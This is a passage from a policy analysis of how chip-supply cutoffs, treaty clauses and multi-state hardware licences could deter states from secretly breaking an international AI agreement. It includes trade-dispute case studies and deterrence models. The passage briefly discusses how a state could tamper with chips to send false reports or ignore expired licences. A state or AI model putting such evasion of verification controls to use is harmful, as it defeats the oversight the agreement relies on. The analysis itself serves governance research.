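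However, a shortage of rare earths would do little to slow an American AI project. Rare-earth magnets go into hard drives, cooling equipment and chipmaking machines, but data centres that already had their chips would keep running. The pressure on the government would come from carmakers, arms manufacturers and investors. That might be enough to change a trade policy, but a government that expected a decisive lead in AI might put up with idle car factories for a few months.

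A more serious weakness is that China uses the same threat in other disputes, so keeping the agreement would not protect the United States from it. Suppose American leaders think there is a 50% chance that China will restrict rare earth exports in the next few years even if the United States complies, and an 80% chance if inspectors catch it tampering. Getting caught then adds only 30 percentage points to the risk. China could make the threat more effective by promising not to restrict these exports as long as the United States kept the chip agreement, but it would then give up its best leverage in trade disputes.

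Other states might also doubt a Chinese accusation, especially after the unproven claims about Nvidia's H20. A finding by inspectors from several blocs would help. China could also help its case by limiting its controls to the United States, since the April 2025 rules also hurt countries whose support it would need.

The United States could retaliate, as it did with design software in May 2025, and China still depends on foreign chipmaking equipment. A Chinese penalty might therefore end in another truce that let the American project continue. Even so, a Chinese threat to punish the United States is more credible than a Dutch or Taiwanese one. The allies could support a Chinese cutoff by, for example, declining to sell the United States extra rare earths from Australia or magnets from Japan. This would be much less risky than imposing a cutoff themselves because they would not have to stop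 any existing trade, though Washington would certainly press them to sell.

### Nexperia and the Dutch retreat

The 50% ownership rule also affected Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips for cars and other products, because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The government feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving production and knowledge out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put Wingtech's shares under outside management.

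China replied on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's operations in China. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its chips in China, so the block cut off most of its finished products. Other companies made similar chips, but carmakers had to test and approve any replacement. Honda stopped production at a Mexican factory on 28 October and cut output in the United States and Canada. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the carmakers were highly sensitive to the cutoff but less vulnerable, because they could have changed suppliers given more time.

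The Dutch government negotiated with Beijing while Nexperia stopped sending wafers to its own Chinese factory in a dispute over payment and control. The truce between Trump and Xi did more to end the deadlock. China began granting exemptions for civilian exports in early November, and on 19 November Karremans suspended the order as a gesture of goodwill.

China had made the minister back down, but Wingtech did not get Nexperia back because the court's measures stayed in place. In November 2026 the court went further and barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). Wingtech could face penalties of up to €300 million. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Court-appointed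 officials are now looking for investors who might buy a stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

The company may be splitting in two. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they built a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). If the allegation is true, the cutoff hurt European customers but also gave both sides a reason to end the dependence that made it effective.

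The main lesson for a chip agreement is that a rival can retaliate quickly. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from servicing its machines in China after a violation, China could hurt European carmakers long before its own chip output fell. The case also suggests that penalties should be imposed by a body that a minister cannot overrule, since Karremans could withdraw the order to calm a dispute with Beijing but not the court's rulings.

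### Taiwan and South Africa

South Africa ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1997, and Taiwan has since kept a liaison office in Pretoria, the administrative capital. In 2024 the South African government told Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg and turn it into a trade office. The foreign ministry said this would reflect the "non-political and non-diplomatic nature of the relationship" (DIRCO, *Taipei Liaison Office relocation mischaracterised*, 2024). Taiwan believed China was behind the demand. In July 2025 South Africa downgraded and renamed the office without Taiwan's agreement.

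On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 products, including integrated circuits, to South Africa. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) described this as the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country close to China. The controls were due to start in late November. Two days after the announcement, Taiwan suspended the process because South Africa had asked for talks, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The controls never took effect, so they did not measurably change supplies.

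South Africa's request may not be the only reason for the quick suspension. Daily Investor suggests that officials reconsidered, possibly because of the effect on companies such as TSMC. China had also accused Taiwan of destabilising global supply chains. South Africa could have retaliated, since it is one of the world's two largest producers of palladium, which some chip packages contain.

Taiwan's threat led to talks but no settlement. South African members of parliament backed moving Taiwan's office to Johannesburg on 14 October 2026, according to The Rio Times' *SA MPs Back Taiwan Office Move on 14 October* (2026). In November the foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told parliament that the decision was not negotiable, according to Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *南非要求“台湾代表处”迁址三年未果，双方陷僵局* (2026). The office is still in Pretoria, but this may have little to do with chips. Taiwan owns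 the building, and South Africa's constitutional protection of property limits the government's power to force it out.

Taiwan's foreign minister said in November 2025 that chip controls were still among the measures under assessment, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025). But if Taiwan hesitated to restrict a minor customer, it would presumably hesitate far more to restrict the United States.

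### How the cases compare

| Supplier and target | Target's economy | Substitutes | First visible harm | Did the supplier get what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea | About a third the size of Japan's | Good for most hydrogen fluoride, partial for EUV photoresist | Imports from Japan fell within a month, with no clear loss of chip output | Largely, but almost four years later and perhaps for other reasons |
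| China, United States | About 1.5 times the size of China's | Few for heavy rare earths | A car factory closed within two months | Partly: Washington reversed recent measures but kept older chip controls |
| China, Netherlands | Less than a tenth the size of China's | Available, but slow to approve | A car factory stopped within four weeks | Partly: the minister backed down but the court did not |
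| Taiwan, South Africa | About half the size of Taiwan's | Untested | None | Talks, but no settlement |

This table can't be used to estimate a success rate. It covers four prominent disputes, and other cases could give a different picture. It leaves out threats that worked in private and cutoffs that governments considered but never tried. The outcomes are also hard to classify. Even if the four disputes were a random sample with two clear successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

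None of the four cases shows what happens when a small supplier punishes its own protector, as Taiwan or the Netherlands would have to do if the United States tampered with chips. Only China acted against a stronger economy, and it is a great power with no American protection to lose. Japan and South Korea were both American allies, but neither protected the other, and Washington could urge them to settle. If Washington were the violator, no outside power would be as well placed to mediate.

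A cutoff over tampering would give suppliers some of the same leverage, because EUV machines and HBM are at least as hard to replace as the goods in these disputes, and a supplier could impose licensing rules just as quickly. However, pressure on an AI project would build much more slowly than it did on carmakers, which were hurt fastest because they keep few spare parts and a missing component stops the production line.

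The violator would also have to do more to satisfy the supplier. Trump could suspend the ownership rule, and Karremans could suspend the Nexperia order, publicly and without giving up anything they had already gained. A state that had secretly trained a forbidden model would have to admit to the project, open its data centres to inspectors and delete the model. Because the state might keep a copy, the supplier would have to decide whether to resume deliveries without being sure that the violation had ended.

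## How certain the penalty must be, and whether it can be promised in advance

Past cutoffs cannot show how likely a penalty must be to deter a government from tampering, but a simple model can at least show how that likelihood trades off against the size of the penalty. Aarne and Petrie built such a model in reply to the criticism that states would always be too tempted to break an AI agreement. Their model does not include a supply-chain penalty, but one is easy to add.

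### When cheating pays

Two rival states or blocs have joined an agreement based on governed chips. Each can keep to it or secretly break it. If one discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to develop AI without restrictions. Four quantities matter:

- U(C) is the value to each state of an agreement that holds and preserves today's rough balance of power. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1, and they measure everything else against it.
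- U(W) is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a destructive war or a loss of control over AI systems.
- P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race if it is the first to cheat. This is close to 0.5 if the other side finds out quickly, and higher if the cheat has time to build a lead.

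Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Cheating therefore pays if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) > 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1. Cheating is then worthwhile only if P(W|D) is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A state would need odds of roughly 3 to 1 in its favour, and Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would make such odds very unlikely.

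The 10% risk is roughly consistent with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume that the risk would be higher in an uncoordinated race. The figure of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that only wanted to keep its present position would put it near 1.

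The result depends heavily on that choice. If U(W) is 2, the threshold falls from 0.74 to 0.56. Aarne and Petrie also give a level of risk above which cheating is never worthwhile, but they state it wrongly as 1 / U(W). Their inequality gives 1 − 1 / U(W), which matches only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) is 4, a state that is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe will be deterred only by a risk above 75%, not 25%.

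The need for a supply-chain penalty also depends on the type of agreement. Under a verification agreement, the injured state can respond as soon as it detects cheating, because its own chips aren't restricted. Under a ruleset agreement, its chips may stay locked while the cheater's run freely, so P(W|D) is probably higher. With U(W) at 2 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating is worth only 0.9 if P(W|D) is 0.5, so no further penalty is necessary. A supply-chain penalty matters most when the first state to cheat can build a substantial lead.

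### Adding a cutoff

The following extension is an illustration with invented numbers and is not part of Aarne and Petrie's work. It subtracts an expected penalty from the value of cheating:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) − q × s × L

Here *q* is the chance that inspectors detect the tampering and identify the state responsible, *s* is the chance that suppliers then impose a cutoff, and *L* is the violator's loss if they do. An *L* of 0.5 means the loss equals half of what the agreement is worth to the violator.

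Suppose that U(W) is 2, P(doom) is 0.1 and P(W|D) is 0.7. Without a penalty, cheating is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26. The expected penalty must exceed 0.26 to bring that below 1. If *q* is 0.8 and *L* is 0.5, then *s* must exceed 0.26 / 0.4, or 0.65. If *L* is only 0.3, even a certain cutoff (*s* = 1) gives an expected penalty of 0.24, which is too small.

| Chance of detection and attribution (*q*) | *L* = 0.3 | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 0.8 |
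|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | *s* above 0.65 |
| 0.8 | Impossible | *s* above 0.65 | *s* above 0.41 |
| 0.95 | *s* above 0.91 | *s* above 0.55 | *s* above 0.34 |

Factory sampling at 1 in 1,000 would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised devices about 63% of the time. Even if every discovery led to the right culprit, suppliers would have to be at least 83% likely to act when *L* is 0.5. Nothing in the Dutch record suggests that the Netherlands alone would be close to that likely to cut off the United States, though a cutoff of Taiwan with American backing might be that likely.

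The penalty can also fail to deter cheating if winning is valuable enough. If U(W) is 3 instead of 2, cheating is worth 1.89, so the expected penalty has to exceed 0.89. With *q* at 0.8, the loss would have to be greater than the whole value of the agreement, even if suppliers were certain to act.

### What the model leaves out

A cutoff would also slow the violator's AI project and so reduce its chance of winning. In the example, each 10-percentage-point drop in P(W|D) reduces the value of cheating by 0.18. If a violator knew that a cutoff would reduce its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.55, cheating would be worth 0.99, and it would have no reason to cheat even if it lost nothing else. (*L* should then include only other losses, such as export revenue, to avoid counting the same harm twice.) But this effect would be small if the race were short, since a cutoff takes months to reduce computing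 capacity, or if the dispute also disrupted the rival's chip supply.

A more serious problem is that the formula subtracts the same loss whether the violator wins or not. A state with a decisive lead in AI might be able to force its suppliers to resume deliveries. If so, the threat of a cutoff would do little to deter a state that expects to win, because the cutoff would do lasting harm only if the state lost the race and no catastrophe occurred. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. With *q* at 0.8 and *L* at 0.5, even a certain cutoff would reduce the value of cheating by only 0.27 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.11, which is less than half of what is needed.

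Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, which makes cheating more tempting than it is in their model. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the value of cheating in the example rises from 1.26 to 1.34. But leaders might consider a catastrophe much worse than defeat. If they value catastrophe at −2.6 and defeat at 0, the value of cheating falls from 1.26 to 1, and they would be deterred without a penalty.

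The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this second possibility. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. One state may start ahead, and the cost of a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less and are almost level. Between these extremes, there are cases where both would pause if they trusted each other, and cases where the leader pauses but the state behind races because it still sees a chance to overtake.

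That last case is awkward for a supply-chain penalty because China is behind the United States in computing power and has less left to lose from a cutoff than other producer states. The penalty might therefore be weaker for the state with more reason to cheat.

Both models also treat cheating as all or nothing. Aarne and Petrie note that real behaviour would range from refusing one inspection to running a secret data centre. Suppliers might respond to a refused inspection with a small penalty, but a single value of *s* cannot represent that.

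### Penalties written into an agreement

Governments could try to raise *s* by agreeing on penalties before anyone cheats. The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban very large training runs and put all but the smallest clusters of AI chips under monitoring. The draft covers much more than tampering, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

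An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A state accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

The council's weakness is that it acts only by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for an accused member. The United States could block a finding against itself, and even the inspection that might support one. Excluding the accused state from the vote would solve this in principle, but the United States and China would each have to accept that rule before joining. Scher and colleagues built the council around those two governments because no agreement would work without them.

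The draft partly makes up for this by letting states act individually. If there is credible evidence of a serious violation, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Other members promise not to retaliate against these actions if they are measured. The draft lists trade restrictions separately, as something to try first, and the promise does not clearly cover them. The United States would therefore have to tolerate a justified Chinese cyberattack, but could still argue that it was free to retaliate against a Dutch export ban. An agreement that relied on supply cutoffs would need to protect them from retaliation at least as well as the draft protects Protective Actions.

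Even a well-worded promise would depend on the leaders in office. Barnett lists leaders' unwillingness to commit to enforcement as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He also expects leaders who were worried enough to limit their own AI development to be willing to punish others. That is plausible for a rival such as China, but less so for the Netherlands or Taiwan, which could fear losing American protection more than they fear dangerous AI.

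The consensus rule works differently for chipmaking equipment, which members may not transfer, even to one another, unless the council approves. China could therefore stop ASML from sending new machines to American factories by withholding its consent, and the Netherlands would be bound to comply. The Dutch government would not have to choose to start a dispute with Washington.

A promise to withhold new machines would be strong, but the penalty would be slow, probably taking at least two years to affect computing capacity. Withholding finished chips would work faster. Their transfer also needs approval, from a technical body whose decisions either council member can veto, but the draft says approval should normally be given. The draft leaves a fuller list of equipment to an annex, which would have to settle whether spare parts are covered.

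China could abuse the same power, for example by blocking machines for a new factory in Arizona to win a concession on tariffs, and the United States could do the same to China. Under the draft, the council should base its decision on the risk that the recipient will divert the equipment or leave the agreement, but there is no court to enforce that test.

The risk of an undeserved cutoff also weakens deterrence, as with China's rare-earth controls. If an honest member has a 10% chance of an unjustified cutoff that lowers its payoff by 0.5, complying is worth 0.95 instead of 1. The expected penalty for cheating in the earlier example must then exceed 0.31. With *q* at 0.8 and *L* at 0.5, *s* has to rise from 0.65 to about 0.78.

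A violator could also withdraw, which the draft allows with 12 months' notice if the departing state gives up its monitored chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or makes them permanently unusable. The United States would have to close most of its AI data centres and Intel's advanced factories. A government determined to leave would be unlikely to do this voluntarily. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and they cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

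### Operating licences that several states must renew

The notes to the draft mention a stronger option that Scher and colleagues do not adopt. Every new AI chip could have a hardware lock that requires several states to renew the chip's licence regularly. If a member cheated or left, the others would stop renewing its licences, and its chips would shut down.

This would work much faster than a cutoff because it would affect chips already in use. It would also cost suppliers fewer sales, at least directly, because ASML could keep selling machines and SK hynix could keep selling memory while the violator's data centres stood idle. Like the equipment rule, it would take effect by default, since the chips would stop working unless other governments acted.

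The number of approvals required is crucial. Aarne and Petrie describe one version in which a licence from the government of the country where the chip operates is enough. That could help a government control companies, but it would be useless against the government itself. In another version, a licence from any one of several major states is enough. This protects against abuse, because a chip would stop only if all of those states withheld a licence. But a violator among them could license its own chips.

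Suppose five states can issue licences and the violator is one of them. Each of the other four has a 50% chance of refusing to renew a proven violator's licence. At each quarterly renewal, each also has a 5% chance of refusing to renew an honest state's licence, by mistake or to gain leverage. A state always approves its own chips, and the others decide independently.

| Approvals needed, out of 5 | Chance that a proven violator's chips stop at the next renewal | Chance that an honest state's chips stop at least once in a year |
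|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 31% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 69% | 5% |
| 5 | 94% | 56% |

Requiring four approvals looks like the best compromise with these numbers, but real governments would not decide independently. If the United States were the violator, Japan and the Netherlands might both renew its licences for fear of losing American protection. If China formed a bloc with one other licensing state, the two could shut down an honest rival.

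Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in ruleset agreements, where chips need regular software updates that the main member states must approve. A state that had learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could refuse to approve updates for everyone else. Its rivals' chips would lock while its own kept running, so the mechanism meant to punish a violator would give it an advantage. They suggest letting a smaller group, perhaps a majority, temporarily extend the existing software. But for licences, a majority rule would make it harder to shut down a violator.

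Aarne and Petrie also suggest a fallback that would limit the harm from abuse. Chips without a current approval could still do some basic work, such as running models already known to be safe. A hospital's AI system would therefore keep running during a political dispute. The violator would also keep some benefits of its chips but lose those it needed for new research. Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be very hard to build into early versions.

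Licences depend on the same hardware that the violator has tampered with. If its engineers can make a chip send false reports, they may also be able to make it ignore an expired licence. Expiry would still disable any chips they had not altered, which could be most of the country's stock if they had altered chips one by one. It would probably fail if they had hidden a flaw in the design of every chip.

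The strongest members may not accept such locks. Aarne and Petrie think major states would insist on a veto over new rules so that others could not unite against them. These states would presumably be even more reluctant to let others switch off their data centres. Smaller states might share one vote as a group, which could give the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan a say without exposing any one of them to all of the US government's anger. A producer state that left the agreement could also start making chips without locks, and suppliers would then need to cut it off to slow it down.

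### Joint decisions by suppliers

Suppliers could promise one another to act together once an agreed body had confirmed a violation. This would address free-riding, because the Netherlands would no longer have to guess whether Japan would join in. To make the promise more credible, members could issue export licences for chip inputs that expired every few months unless inspectors certified that the buyer's country was complying. A Dutch minister who wanted to protect Washington would then have to break the agreement openly instead of just delaying a decision.

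Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for joint export controls. CoCom coordinated Western restrictions on selling semiconductors and other goods to communist countries during the Cold War. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts exports that could help a country build nuclear weapons. These groups show that suppliers can coordinate for decades, but both were designed to restrict sales to outsiders, not to punish their strongest member. The United States also has great influence within the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exempted India from one of its main rules in 2008 after heavy American lobbying.

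Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance, already includes most of the necessary suppliers. The United States, Japan, South Korea and four other countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Netherlands and Germany joined the following June, as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories. Taiwan attended the founding summit as a guest but did not sign.

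Pax Silica's founding declaration does not oblige members to enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, though the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers have called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could do so. The Elcano Royal Institute, writing before the June expansion, described it as a non-binding declaration of intent that created no new agreements between states. The Dutch government would therefore not break any promise made under Pax Silica by refusing to join a cutoff.

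Later additions have not obviously changed this. In June the United States announced $50 million in aid and a platform called Pax Pass to ease the movement of valuable AI supply-chain goods. Nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate declaration favouring growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That is an unpromising basis for an agreement limiting how states use their chips.

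The United States and nine partners have since signed a further "San Francisco Declaration", according to *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), a report from Bureaucracy Times, a small news site. The report describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but how governments will pay for and monitor them is still unclear. Cargo checks might help track chips, but they would not oblige anyone to stop selling to a violator.

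Pax Silica could help penalize a member other than the United States for tampering. Elcano expects allies inside the group to get priority over ordinary customers if supplies are disrupted, and a member caught tampering could lose that priority. Washington would probably decide when to withdraw it, because the group is built around American leadership. Suppliers would need a separate agreement for a penalty that could apply to the United States. Washington would have strong reason to block such an agreement, and the draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" suggests that it would resist a rival group it did not control.

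A group of suppliers could also act like a cartel, using a doubtful inspection result to raise prices or hold back a competitor's chip industry. Requiring a finding by inspectors from several blocs who are independent of the suppliers would reduce this risk but make a quick response less likely.

### Who gains from concentrated production

Inspectors would prefer to watch as few factories as possible. Barnett calls the concentrated chip supply chain "a governance asset" and wants governments to keep chipmaking equipment in countries that are likely to accept verification. Scher and Thiergart point out that finished chips are also easier to monitor if fewer governments have large numbers of them.

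But a penalty based on dependence works only while no state has the whole supply chain at home, and moving even part of the chain could weaken the penalty. In the earlier example, with a 0.8 probability of detection, suppliers can deter cheating if the violator loses 0.5 from a cutoff, but not if it loses 0.3. New American factories could reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0.3 without changing anyone's willingness to act.

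These aims are compatible if each stage of production stays at a few sites but no state has all the stages. The industry is roughly like this today, and states could deliberately keep it that way, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. An agreement could limit how much of the chain any member may have at home, and the equipment rule in Scher and colleagues' draft would give China and the United States a way to enforce such limits on each other.

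The limits would be hard to negotiate. The United States is paying for domestic factories partly because it fears losing access to Taiwan's in a war, and it would have to accept that risk so that other members could punish it. Taiwan and South Korea would gain lasting leverage over every other member and might use it to demand major concessions.

Scher and colleagues mention that states could also preserve leverage by putting important AI infrastructure in third countries that could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The penalty would then no longer depend on where chips are made. But the United States would have to place some of its most valuable data centres where a foreign government could seize them, and that government could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute.
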